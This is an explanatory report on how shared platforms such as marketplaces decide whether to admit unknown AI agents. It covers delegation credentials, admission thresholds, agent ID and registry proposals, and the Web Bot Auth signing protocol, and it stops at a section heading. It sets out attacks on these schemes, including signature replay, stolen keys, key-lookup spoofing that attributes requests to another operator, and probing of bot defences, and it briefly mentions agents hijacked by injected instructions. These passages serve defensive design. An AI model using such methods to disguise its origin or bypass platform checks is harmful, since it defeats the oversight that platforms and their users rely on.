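# Admission control for unknown third-party AI agents on shared platforms

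## What admitting an unknown agent involves

Admission control means deciding who may enter a shared service and on what terms. Online marketplaces have long applied it to human buyers and sellers, through registration, payment checks and bans. They are now also used by AI agents, which are software in which a language model plans and takes actions, such as searching, negotiating or paying, to reach a goal. Other companies build and run many of these agents, and a marketplace may know neither the company nor the customer behind a given request.

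Suppose a small accounting firm asks an AI agent to find suitable printer toner cartridges and buy them for no more than $60. The agent contacts an online marketplace that has never dealt with it and asks to open an account and place an order. The accounting firm is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The *operator* is the software company that runs the agent on rented servers and sends its requests. The marketplace is the *platform*, a shared service whose owner or rules determine who may take part. The marketplace must now make an *admission decision*, which is whether to refuse the agent, admit it with limits or admit it fully.

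An AI agent differs from an ordinary shopping script because it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before starting again. The loop lets an agent change its approach when something fails. It also means that the operator cannot list beforehand everything a broadly capable agent might do on a site.

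The principal and operator can be the same person, as when someone runs an open-source agent at home to do their own shopping. When they differ, the platform usually deals only with the operator. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), from Cloudflare, whose network stands between many websites and their visitors, describes the problem as servers seeing intermediaries that hide the user. For example, Meta's personal agent, Muse, works in a browser on a cloud machine. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome found that 99.3% of sampled Muse requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure. A marketplace that trusts home internet connections and distrusts data centres would therefore treat nearly every Muse user as suspect, whoever they were.

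### Four separate questions

The marketplace has four things to find out or decide about the toner agent. *Authentication* means checking whether the message comes from the holder of a known key or account. *Authorisation* means establishing what the principal has allowed, in this case buying toner for up to $60. *Admission* means deciding whether to let the agent in, which is the marketplace's own choice and does not follow from the other answers. *Monitoring* means tracking how the agent behaves once it is inside.

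A good answer to one of these questions is little help in answering the others. A known operator may run an agent for a fraudster, and a fully authorised agent may ask for something the marketplace does not sell to anyone. *Use Cases and Requirements for Network Admission of AI Agent Instances* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, makes similar distinctions for company networks. It covers only whether a running agent may reach a given part of the network, which is narrower than admission to a marketplace. It requires that passing this check must not imply unrestricted authority in the applications behind it, and that an agent must not automatically inherit all of its principal's authority. Both rules apply to the toner agent, since the accounting firm may have a marketplace account with a credit line that it never meant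 the agent to use.

Authorisation can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that sends an agent to negotiate for server hardware and mistakenly sets its limit at $20,000. The company corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of talks, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. The buyer did not authorise this purchase, even though both the buyer and its agent are genuine and nobody has attacked anything. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Rechecking the agent's authority before the final commitment would have caught the error, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to undo the purchase.

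Monitoring matters because a check at admission covers only one moment. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report on a Cloudflare tool that tracks a visitor's behaviour throughout a session. In one 24-hour period it made 206 million evaluations across more than 73,000 sites. Suspicious behaviour often appeared mid-session, and control often passed from a person to an agent and back, for example when a shopper browsed and then left the checkout to an assistant. Lee and Elmore, whose employer sells the tool, give no rate for either pattern, so their report is evidence that both occur but not of how common they are.

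### Signatures and credentials

Most of the checks a platform can run on an unknown agent rely on digital signatures. The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a *private key* that the signer keeps secret and a *public key* that anyone may have. The software combines the private key with a message to produce a short string called the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature matches the message. Changing even one character of the message makes the test fail, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. An operator can also use this technique to sign each web request its agents send. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that this gives the website an identifier it can log, limit, allow or block.

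An eavesdropper could still copy a signed message and send it again. Signers therefore include an expiry time, or the platform sends a new random number for the agent to sign. A valid signature on that number shows that the agent currently has access to the private key.

A *credential* is a signed statement by one party about another. The accounting firm could sign a statement that the holder of a certain key may spend up to $60 on toner until Friday. This would be a *delegation credential*, a signed statement that a principal has given an agent certain powers within stated limits. The marketplace would check it in several steps:

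1. The signature fits the text, so nobody has altered the limit.
2. The signing key really belongs to the accounting firm, which the marketplace must learn from a source it already trusts.
3. The agent can sign a fresh random number with the key that the credential names, so it has not merely copied someone else's document.
4. The credential has not expired, and the firm has not withdrawn it.

The second step is the hard one for an unknown agent. A platform can verify mathematically that a particular key signed a statement, but somebody has to vouch that the key belongs to a real firm. An *agent ID*, an identifier that points to a particular agent and to information about it, is even weaker evidence on its own. Shang and colleagues call it "an assertion, not proof" unless cryptography binds it to an authenticated key or credential.

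A valid signature also doesn't prove that the signed content is true. Reid and colleagues point out that when a participant signs the log of its own agents' actions, the signature shows that the participant vouches for the log, but the events in it may not have happened. The same is true of an *attestation*, which is signed evidence from a device, auditor or issuer about a property of the agent, such as the code it runs. Its reliability depends on the signer's honesty and competence. Anyone who steals a private key can also produce signatures that pass every test.

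### The admission threshold

After all these checks the marketplace will still not know whether the toner agent is harmful. It has to decide under uncertainty, and a small calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is harmful, *B* the benefit to the marketplace of admitting an honest agent (one whose operator and principal use it within the rules), and *L* the loss from admitting a harmful one. Refusal brings nothing and costs nothing. Admission then has an expected value of

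(1 − p) × B − p × L

which is positive exactly when

p < B / (B + L).

Suppose the marketplace earns $2 from an honest agent's purchase and loses an average of $500 to a harmful agent through disputed payments, lost goods and staff time. The marketplace breaks even when the chance that an agent is harmful is 2/502, or about 0.4%, so this is the threshold. Among a thousand agents at that level of risk, about four harmful ones cost $2,000 and 996 honest ones bring in $1,992. If the harmful share rises to 1%, the marketplace loses $5,000 to harmful agents and earns only $1,980 from honest ones.

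The rule also shows how strong the evidence must be. The marketplace should admit an agent when the odds that it is harmful are below B/L, here 1 to 250. If 1% of unknown agents are harmful, the odds are 1 to 99, so a check makes admission worthwhile only if honest agents pass it more than about two and a half times as often as harmful ones do. A signature that any operator can create in a minute would not meet that standard, since a fraudster can create one just as easily. The marketplace can instead raise the B/L threshold with a spending cap, which reduces L.

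The formula includes only the marketplace's own gains and losses. If sellers bear $400 of the $500, a marketplace that counts only its own losses will set L at $100, and its threshold will rise to about 2%, nearly five times as lenient. The formula also leaves out the loss to the accounting firm that cannot buy its toner after a wrongful refusal. And because L is an average, it doesn't show how large a single loss can be. If one harmful agent in a hundred costs $50,000 and the others cost nothing, L is still $500, but a small marketplace might not survive the $50,000 loss.

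A more serious weakness is that *p* depends on the rule. Attackers learn which evidence gets an agent admitted and then obtain it, so the share of harmful agents among those that pass will tend to grow after the marketplace has measured it. Lee and Elmore call a version of this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem", in which a site that always answers suspected bots in the same way makes it easy for a hostile developer to probe and work out its defences. Cloudflare's planned remedies include responding at random, sometimes letting suspected automated traffic through and sometimes blocking or challenging it. This would also turn away some honest agents for no reason that their operators could discover or correct. An attacker can also present many identities as independent customers, so that what the marketplace treats as many small, separate risks is actually one large risk.

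### What the traffic figures count

Published traffic statistics don't measure *p*, though a marketplace with no history of its own might look to them for an estimate. Their headline numbers differ mainly because they count different requests. More than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare's network is automated, according to the company's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). IBM's *The web’s top user?* gives Cloudflare's figure as 57.6% of web requests in June. That figure covers requests for HTML web pages and leaves out video streaming, mobile apps and email, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses the same Cloudflare data service but counts all web requests, and gives a bot share of 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier.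 The 35.5% figure is provisional, and part of the latest rise looks like a change in classification, because the share jumped by about two points on the same day in several unrelated countries.

The security company Thales (2026) reports that 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 was automated, with "bad bots" making up 40% of all traffic and benign automation 13%. Thales therefore classed about three quarters of automated traffic as harmful, but this share doesn't justify a marketplace refusing every agent. The company monitors the applications it defends, where attacks concentrate, and it counts requests of all kinds, including attempts to take over accounts. Very few of those requests come from anything like a purchasing agent with a signed delegation.

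Agents that act for a particular user still make up a small share of AI traffic. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but Pogorelec reports that two Meta crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, made about half of them. Agentic browsers, which operate websites much as a person would, made 58.2 million requests in September. Three months at that rate would equal about 0.7% of the quarter's total. The share was also small in 2025, when agents that carry out browser-style tasks accounted for 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in data from the security company HUMAN, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026).

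This share is growing quickly, however. DataDome's figure for agentic browsers was only 12.5 million in August, and Muse, which became fully available on September 22, accounted for a third of September's total. Of the Muse requests in DataDome's sample, 8.9% reached login, payment, account-creation, shopping-cart or form pages. Form pages made up 81% of those, so about 1.7% of the sampled requests reached the other sensitive pages. These counts probably miss some agents, since an agent that uses an ordinary browser and gives no bot name can pass for a person. They also don't measure how often an unknown purchasing agent is harmful, so a marketplace will have to learn that from the agents it admits.

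### Where a platform has the power to refuse

An admission decision also requires someone with the authority to make it. Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent and can set each agent's permissions. Under *federated governance*, several organisations send agents into a shared environment with common rules, which the participants negotiate or a mediating party sets. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common rules and no central authority.

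Unknown agents are rare under singular governance, because the organisation knows where each of its agents came from. Its main problems are errors that spread from one of its own agents to another. Admission control mostly belongs under federated governance. Reid and colleagues place marketplaces in this category, with the marketplace mediating among participants whose interests diverge. Such a platform can bind its participants through an agreement that covers conduct, liability and disputes. It also runs the infrastructure they use to deal with each other, so it can check identities, watch for patterns across many agents and suspend an offender.

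The toner agent starts in the open tier. Reid and colleagues place customers in the federated tier if they are trusted and have agreed to the business's terms, and in the open tier if they have not authenticated themselves or the business cannot rely on them to keep its terms. A marketplace with a public website therefore has both an open and a federated environment, and admission moves an agent from the first to the second. An agent that has agreed to the terms may still break them, because its conduct depends on how the model interprets them while it is running.

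The tiers are an analytical scheme based on the research literature and on consultations with industry in mid-2026. Several of the marketplace examples concern automated pricing and bidding systems, and the scheme's authors found that businesses rarely connect their agents to one another by design. The scheme helps identify who could act on a given risk, but it does not show how well any particular control works.

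In open environments, no party has the authority to issue identities to every agent, set rules for them all or order one to shut down. A commercial agent service can give identifiers to the agents it hosts, but agents that people run on their own machines have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary and limiting the harm it could do. Any participant can also refuse to deal with an unknown agent, but that refusal doesn't bind anyone else. An agent that cheats one participant can approach the next under a different identity, and without a shared way of establishing identity, the second participant can't reliably tell that it is the same agent.

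## What an agent's identity refers to

Before a marketplace can recognise a returning agent, it has to decide what counts as the same agent. Suppose an agent buys toner for an accounting firm and disputes the payment after delivery, and the marketplace concludes that the dispute is fraudulent. The marketplace could ban the language model that planned the purchase, the shopping product built on that model, the single software run that placed the order, the company that operates the product, or the accounting firm. An agent ID can refer to any of these five, and the choice determines whom the ban affects.

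| What the ID names | How long it lasts | Whom a ban affects |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Until the developer retrains it | Everyone whose agent uses that model |
| Product (a model with its instructions and tools) | Until the operator changes the set-up | Every customer of that product |
| Instance (one run or session) | From milliseconds to years | That run only |
| Operator | As long as the company exists | All the operator's customers |
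| Principal | As long as the person or firm exists | That customer, whichever agent it uses |

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can easily produce an ID for the model by computing a *hash* of them, a short string that works as a fingerprint. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes this hash as only a "partial identifier", because two agents built from the same release share it. The hash also stays the same when an attacker takes over an agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), most identity-related weaknesses arise in the configured product, where someone can inject instructions, steal credentials or abuse tools without changing the model. One configured product may also run as thousands of processes at once. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) therefore gives each running copy its own identity, separate from that of its principal.

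*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two legal purposes for an ID. *Thin* identification ties each action to a human principal, so that a court can hold someone responsible. *Thick* identification sorts AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can change an agent's own behaviour. The article uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show why deterrence depends on goals. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If the twins are equally happy when either of them succeeds, punishing only one also fails. A penalty meant to change behaviour has to reach everything that shares the goal, and a marketplace can't reliably see an agent's goals.

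### IDs attached to instances

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching IDs to instances, where an instance is a user together with a history of interaction. For a chatbot, this is roughly one chat session. Two sessions with the same product can behave differently because their users gave different instructions, or because an attacker hijacked one of them. Information about the product alone would not reveal these differences.

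Their ID contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which are pieces of information stored in the ID or behind a link. Each gives the marketplace something different to act on:

- The identifier lets the marketplace block one agent and report it to its operator. If several services report the same identifier, the operator can investigate and shut the agent down.
- A system card, which describes a product's tests and known weaknesses, helps the marketplace choose precautions. It might review every action of a product that is easy to hijack.
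- A certification gives the result of a third party's check. For example, an auditor might search the agent's current session for injected instructions.
- An incident history lists earlier failures. It can cover this instance, this user, or everyone on a particular version of the product.
- Links to ancestors and descendants show which agents created this one and which it has created. If an agent starts several helpers to make scam calls, investigators can follow the links from one call back to the original agent and its user.

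Chan and colleagues would begin with the system card, the product's incident history and the ancestry links. They would add the user's identity only when the stakes are high, and might show it only to public authorities.

These attributes can be inaccurate even when the ID's signature is valid. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card. An ID linking to that card could have passed every check and still described an older model.

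An operator gains little from an ID that mainly helps other people complain about its agents, so the proposal relies on outside pressure. Governments could require banks to collect IDs for large transactions. Online services could let agents with IDs skip the puzzles that screen out bots, and slow down agents without them. Businesses and personal assistants could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, is the precedent. It became normal without central enforcement as browsers warned users about sites that lacked it. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, and say that agents without IDs should keep some access.

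A rate limit would hinder a fraudster who needs hundreds of orders but would hardly affect a firm that buys toner once a month. To enforce it, though, the marketplace has to recognize which requests come from the same agent, and an agent with no ID can return from a new network address and look like a new visitor.

### Copies, swaps, mergers and very short lives

If someone copies the toner agent a thousand times, banning one instance leaves the other copies running. Chan and colleagues would give each copy a new ID linked to the original, so the marketplace could ban the original and all its copies. But a user can avoid the link by pasting the old session's contents into a new one. The marketplace could still use a principal ID to sanction every copy working for the accounting firm, without affecting the copies that the same operator runs for other customers. If the copies share a private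 key, the marketplace can't tell from their signatures which one misbehaved.

An operator might also replace the agent's model and keep everything else. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats the result as the same agent, because its identity record, memory and code continue while the model and host machine are replaceable parts. A ban on the old model would no longer cover the agent. Under the Chan proposal, the product half of the identifier changes too, so the incident history would not carry over unless the new ID linked to the old one. A ban tied to an ID for the persistent agent, its operator or its principal would still apply. Good test results should carry over less easily than bans, because tests of the old model are weak evidence about the new one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to signal material changes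 to a model so that those changes trigger a new attestation.

Identity is harder to assign when agents merge. Suppose the banned toner agent merges with a law firm's agent that has a clean record, and the combined agent draws on both histories. Chan and colleagues would issue a new ID linked to both original agents, because they can keep running separately. Without those links, the merger would hide the bad record. A principal ID supports a sanction only if it names both firms, or if one of them has accepted responsibility for the combined agent. The operators may not know about the merger, since a user can combine two hosted agents' outputs in software at home.

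Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in the online magazine AI Frontiers, want IDs to work for agents that exist for "20 milliseconds or 20 years". An agent that exists for 20 milliseconds is gone before anyone can ban it, so a platform can't sanction it through its instance ID. The ID is still useful as evidence if the operator keeps a record linking it to a principal. Registering each such agent separately could take longer than the agent exists. A registered parent agent could instead sign short-lived IDs for its helpers, and platforms would then sanction the parent or the principal.

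Principal IDs work best across these cases, but Arbel and colleagues argue that holding principals liable is not enough. A principal may be abroad, insolvent or dead, and even a careful one can't foresee or watch every decision its agent makes. They propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which identifiable humans own and AI agents run. It would hold property in its own name, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. A victim could sue it and collect from its assets. Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in charge to guard the certificate and avoid wrongdoing because they need those assets to reach their goals. This prediction comes from economic reasoning and depends on the entity having assets to lose. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering legislation of this kind, and warn that people could use such entities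 to escape liability.

### A different name for each platform

Ordinary principal IDs reduce privacy, because the accounting firm would have to show its name to every site its agent visited. Hadfield and colleagues describe an alternative that came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies. It uses *pairwise pseudonymous identifiers*, each of which refers to someone without revealing who they are and applies between two particular parties. The marketplace would see one stable name for the agent and another platform would see a different one, so the two could not match their records by comparing names.

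The proposal does not specify how to generate the names. One established method is to hash the agent's internal number together with the platform's name and a secret key. The same inputs always produce the same name, and nobody without the key can feasibly link it to the agent's other names.

For the toner agent, the scheme would work in three steps:

1. Issue. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which records the accounting firm as its principal. The registry also stores a profile listing the models and provider behind the agent, its evaluations, what it may do and who authorised that. The agent receives its identifier.
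2. Use. The agent presents the identifier, and the marketplace decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask the registry for particular items in the profile, which the agent may permit. For $60 of toner it might check the spending authority. For a large order on credit it might ask for the principal's name.
3. Unmasking. If the agent causes harm, the marketplace asks the registry to trace the identifier. A neutral third party holds the sensitive records in escrow and releases some or all of them only after due process of law. The marketplace then has a legal person to pursue.

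Unmasking reduces *L*, the loss from admitting a harmful agent. If it let the marketplace recover half of its average $500 loss, the break-even probability of harm would rise from about 0.4% to 0.8%. But a legal request over a single $60 toner order would probably cost more than the order itself, so most of the benefit would come from large losses or repeated small ones.

Hadfield and colleagues attach the identifier to an agent, but they leave open whether one principal could register a second agent under an unrelated name. If the accounting firm could do this, it could return immediately after a ban. To prevent that, the registry would have to tell the marketplace when two names belong to the same principal.

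Pairwise names, which differ from site to site, also make it harder for platforms to warn one another, because only the registry can combine complaints made under different names. Under the Chan proposal, several sites can report the same ID. Pairwise names also add little privacy for purchases of physical goods, because the marketplace needs a delivery address.

### A registry proposal and its standing

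*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry structured like the internet's domain name system. A governance body would set the rules, a single registry operator would keep the central database, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Each agent would receive a permanent identifier containing 20 random consonants, so that no identifier spells a word or becomes valuable as a name. The identifier would stay the same when the agent changed its keys, hardware or registrar, and no other agent could ever receive it.

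The registry would also report how strongly each identity is tied to hardware. The two highest of its five tiers require a separate physical device for each identity, either a security chip in a computer or a portable security token, while the lowest requires only a software key.

This design addresses a different question from the workshop's. The marketplace could use it to confirm that today's agent is the one it dealt with last year, but not to find out who will pay for the damage. Human operators are optional. Drake's May version had an optional field for an operator's email address. The October version bars operator contact details from the central record, though a registrar may hold them separately. The registry cannot revoke an identity, so each platform has to impose its own bans. Because the permanent identifier is the same everywhere, platforms can use it to link an agent's activities,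 which pairwise names are meant to prevent.

The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It is not a standard, and it is not in any of the streams through which the IETF publishes finished documents. The version dated 27 October 2026 expires on 30 April 2027. Drake intends it for "Experimental" status, so it would not become an internet standard even if it were published in that form. Drake runs all three implementations listed in the draft: a registrar in beta testing, and an email service and a chat platform at an earlier stage. The registrar does not yet use the draft's current method of enrolling security chips, which Drake has tried on only four chips.

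### The case for mandatory IDs

The argument for making every agent carry an ID has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sanctions deter bad conduct only if they fall on a party that persists.
2. A platform can recognise that party later only if it has a persistent ID.
3. The ID must lead to a person or company that can be held liable.
4. Every agent should therefore have to carry such an ID.

Sanctions need a lasting target, but a platform can protect itself in other ways. If the toner agent pays in advance by a method it can't reverse, the marketplace risks little even if it never deals with the agent again. Similarly, Hadfield and colleagues note that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would vary the identification requirements for agents by context, asking for more information before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises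 biological materials.

Recognising a returning party doesn't always take a new kind of ID either, because the marketplace already has customer accounts. After an agent-ID draft was announced in March 2026, a mailing-list participant who signed as Warren objected that OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to accounts, already supports this. But Chan and colleagues had pointed out in 2024 that accounts don't distinguish between a user's agents, and that access tokens don't identify an agent from one service to the next. These gaps matter most for harm that moves between platforms. A marketplace worried only about its own repeat offenders can do much with accounts. A new ID won't help it if a banned party can easily get another, which is a risk on permissionless registries such as ERC-8004.

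A more serious objection to requiring that an ID lead to someone liable is that mandatory IDs could become a tool for mass control. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its stored knowledge and its task, so an issuer that had to certify a personal agent as safe would need to see all three. The stored knowledge and task could reveal the user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A government that ran the issuer, or could give it orders, would have this information about a whole population in one place. Independent oversight offers little protection under an authoritarian government. One remedy would be to require full IDs only for the agents of companies and governments. Personal agents would show a user ID and perhaps a model version, and disclosing anything more would require a court order.

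This objection applies fully only to IDs that certify safety. The basic Chan version doesn't require the user's name or instructions. But an auditor certifying a session would read its entire history, which the proposal acknowledges is a privacy problem. Even an identifier alone carries some risk, because sites can record where it appears, much as cookies track browsing, and a government can force an operator to reveal the account behind it.

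Pairwise pseudonyms answer part of the objection. Platforms can't combine their records by name, the registry doesn't need to see the agent's conversations, and the escrow requires a legal procedure before a complaint can reveal a person's identity. But a state that controls its courts can get the legal approval it needs, and the records linking agents to their principals would be an obvious target. Drake concedes that no protocol makes an organisation immune to court orders or seizure, and relies partly on spreading organisations across jurisdictions to limit the damage.

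Voluntary IDs could also become compulsory in practice. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents with IDs come to deal mainly with one another, users without them may have to accept the privacy risks to take part. This supports requiring IDs only where a platform is exposed to serious loss. The marketplace has little reason to ask who the principal is for a prepaid $60 order, but it needs to know who will pay for an order on credit.

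## How websites verify which company's bot is calling

The operator is usually the easiest party to identify, because its software sends the agent's requests. Suppose the toner agent's first request lists a well-known shopping service, Shopper, as its operator. A fraudster's program could use the same name, so the marketplace needs a way to check that the request came from Shopper.

### Older checks

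Web requests normally include a *user-agent string*, a line of text naming the software that sent them. The sender writes this line, so a fraudster can copy anyone's. Honest agents also have a reason to send a string that doesn't identify them. Many drive a real browser such as Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that such an agent may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, even if its operator would like sites to tell it apart.

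A request also comes from an *IP address*, the number that networks use to route the reply. An operator can publish a list of its addresses so that sites can accept its name only from those. Faking an address is harder than copying text, because the reply goes to the address's real user. The method suits a search engine that crawls from its own network, but it works much less well for agents on rented cloud machines, because cloud providers share addresses between customers and reassign them. According to Rijo, a list of approved addresses can be out of date within a week. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

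The domain name system (DNS) normally turns a name such as `shopper.example` into an address. In a *reverse DNS* check, the site looks up the name registered for the visitor's address and checks that it belongs to the claimed operator. The site then looks up that name to confirm that it leads back to the same address, because whoever controls an address can register any name for it. If an agent runs on a rented machine, its address is often registered under the cloud provider's name, so the check identifies only the cloud provider.

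CAPTCHA puzzles test whether a visitor is human. They can't show which company runs an agent, and a fraudster can pay people to solve them. Gradient's *Why web authentication breaks for AI agents* lists other checks designed for human visitors. Rate limits are set for human clicking speeds, and device fingerprinting is designed for one person per device. "Impossible travel" rules flag an account that appears in two distant places within minutes, which can easily happen when an agent runs in data centres on several continents. Gradient invests in companies that build browser agents, so it would benefit if sites relaxed these checks.

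By contrast, an agent that runs in the customer's own browser passes many of these checks. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that such an agent may look like an ordinary logged-in customer to the service.

### How Web Bot Auth works

*Web Bot Auth* is a protocol that lets an operator sign its agents' requests. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, building on an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. For the toner agent it would work as follows:

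1. Shopper generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key on its own domain, at the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The file at this path is its *key directory*.
3. When the toner agent sends a request, Shopper's software chooses which parts to protect, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and signs the result.
4. The marketplace reads Shopper's domain from the request, fetches the key directory over HTTPS and stores a copy for later requests.
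5. It checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.

The two companies need no earlier contact or shared password. A signed request from the toner agent would contain these items:

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | `shopper.example` | Tells the marketplace where to find the operator's keys |
| `@authority` | `market.example` | Ties the signature to one website |
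| `created` | 10:00:00 | Gives the time of signing |
| `expires` | 10:01:00 | Gives the time after which the signature is no longer valid |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key | Picks out the right key from the directory |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | Separates this signature from those made for other purposes |
| `Signature` | A string of random-looking characters | Lets the marketplace test all the items above |

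The real times are counts of seconds since 1970. Another field, `Signature-Input`, lists which parts of the request the signature covers, but not their contents. The marketplace takes the contents from the request it received, rebuilds the text that Shopper should have signed, and tests the signature against it. If a fraudster copies a request that Shopper signed for another shop and sends it to the marketplace, the rebuilt text contains `market.example` instead of the other shop's name, and the test fails.

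Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish three results. A request is *verified* if its signature passes, *invalid* if it fails, and *unverified* if the site can't decide, perhaps because the key directory is offline. An unverified request may well come from an honest sender, so they suggest treating the result as one signal among several. If a request is unsigned, the marketplace can't tell from that whether the visitor is a person, an honest agent or a hostile one.

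The marketplace also has to store each key together with the address it came from. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key on their own domain and sends a properly signed request, and the marketplace stores the key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but names `shopper.example` as the operator. If the marketplace searches its stored keys by `keyid` alone, it will find the fraudster's key and attribute the request to Shopper. Shopper couldn't detect or prevent this, because the marketplace never contacts Shopper's directory.

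Fetching a directory is itself risky because a stranger supplied the address. The marketplace should limit the file size and how long it waits, and refuse addresses inside its own network.

### Replay, stolen keys and new keys

Anyone who copies a signed request can reuse its signature to request any page on the same website until the signature expires. This is possible because the protocol requires the signature to cover only the website's name, the operator's address and the items that describe the signature. The signature in the draft's sample request expires after 11,111 seconds, or just over three hours.

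The signature doesn't cover the body of a request unless the operator adds a hash of the body and signs that too. This matters most at checkout, where the body normally contains the order. Without the hash, someone who copied the toner agent's signature could attach it to an order for something else, and the request would still verify as Shopper's. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body to protect.

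Where it has more to lose, the marketplace can refuse the first attempt and request a new signature that covers the exact page and the body and includes a random number that works only once. Its servers must then share a record of used numbers, and check and update it in one step so that two copies arriving together can't both pass. A short expiry time is simpler but allows replay until the signature expires. The draft recommends at most 24 hours. Rijo reports that Cloudflare suggests about one minute because Cloudflare doesn't check for reused numbers.

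A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests at will. The protocol has no way to revoke a key, so Shopper can only remove it from the directory and wait for each site to replace its stored copy. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep their copies for a day, so a site that fetched the key just before Shopper removed it could keep accepting the thief's requests for another day. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that acts faster, but these help only against copied signatures, since a thief with the key can keep creating new ones.

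Refreshing the stored keys more often would shorten the delay but make sites more dependent on the directory being online. If Shopper's directory failed when many sites' copies were expiring, none of those sites could verify honest requests from Shopper's agents.

Planned key changes are easier. Shopper publishes the new key beside the old one, starts signing with it, and later removes the old one. Sites recognise Shopper by the address of its directory, so it keeps its record with them. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and start again at a new one, which the protocol doesn't try to prevent.

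### Status and adoption

Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard. Meunier and Major, who work for Google and Cloudflare, published the current text on 1 September 2026 as the first version adopted by an IETF working group. It expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The working group has not yet sent it to the IETF's steering group, which must approve it before it becomes a standard.

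According to Rijo, the IETF approved the group's charter on 23 October 2025, and the group had no documents of its own for about ten months afterward, although companies were already using the protocol in production. The format has changed in the meantime, but some agents still send an older version of the `Signature-Agent` field, which sites may choose to accept.

Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025. The same day, it began a trial of a service that lets websites charge crawlers for access, which depends on knowing who operates each crawler. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced a separate category for agents that end users direct. The first group included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Browserbase, which runs browsers for other companies' agents. The payment networks Visa and Mastercard have also built their agent schemes on Web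 Bot Auth.

Google has been more cautious. In its guidance of 4 May 2026, it calls its signing experimental and says it signs only some of its agent's requests. It advises sites to keep using IP addresses and reverse DNS by default, and to treat signatures as extra evidence.

Meta appears to be at an earlier stage. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, head of threat research at DataDome, found that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent and one of its crawlers around 12 October 2026, and had since increased the number. Meta made no announcement, and at the end of October its public documentation still described only address checks. Segura inferred from the traffic that the signing was a test.

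He called the number of signed requests "relatively small" but gave no count or percentage. He concluded that sites still need to detect agents by fingerprinting their browsers. DataDome sells this service, but his advice fits the evidence, because a marketplace that accepted only signed requests from Muse would turn away most Muse users.

The benefit of signing also depends on how many sites check signatures. Browserbase compares a signed identity to a passport, which is useful only where others accept it. Cloudflare checks signatures for the many websites behind its network, but an operator must register its key directory before Cloudflare counts its traffic as verified. The protocol itself doesn't require registration, and Agent Community calls Cloudflare's programme a form of gatekeeping. Operators that don't sign can still qualify through Cloudflare's older methods, either by publishing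 a list of their IP addresses and using a stable user-agent string, or through reverse DNS. All operators must also meet Cloudflare's rules on conduct.

A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), would help sites learn more about an unfamiliar signer through a file that gives the operator's name, contact details, purpose and expected request rate. The operator writes the entries, and nearly all are optional. Registries could collect the addresses of these files. The marketplace could use the file to find whom to contact when something goes wrong, or to notice that an agent is sending far more requests than its operator predicted.

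### One key for millions of users

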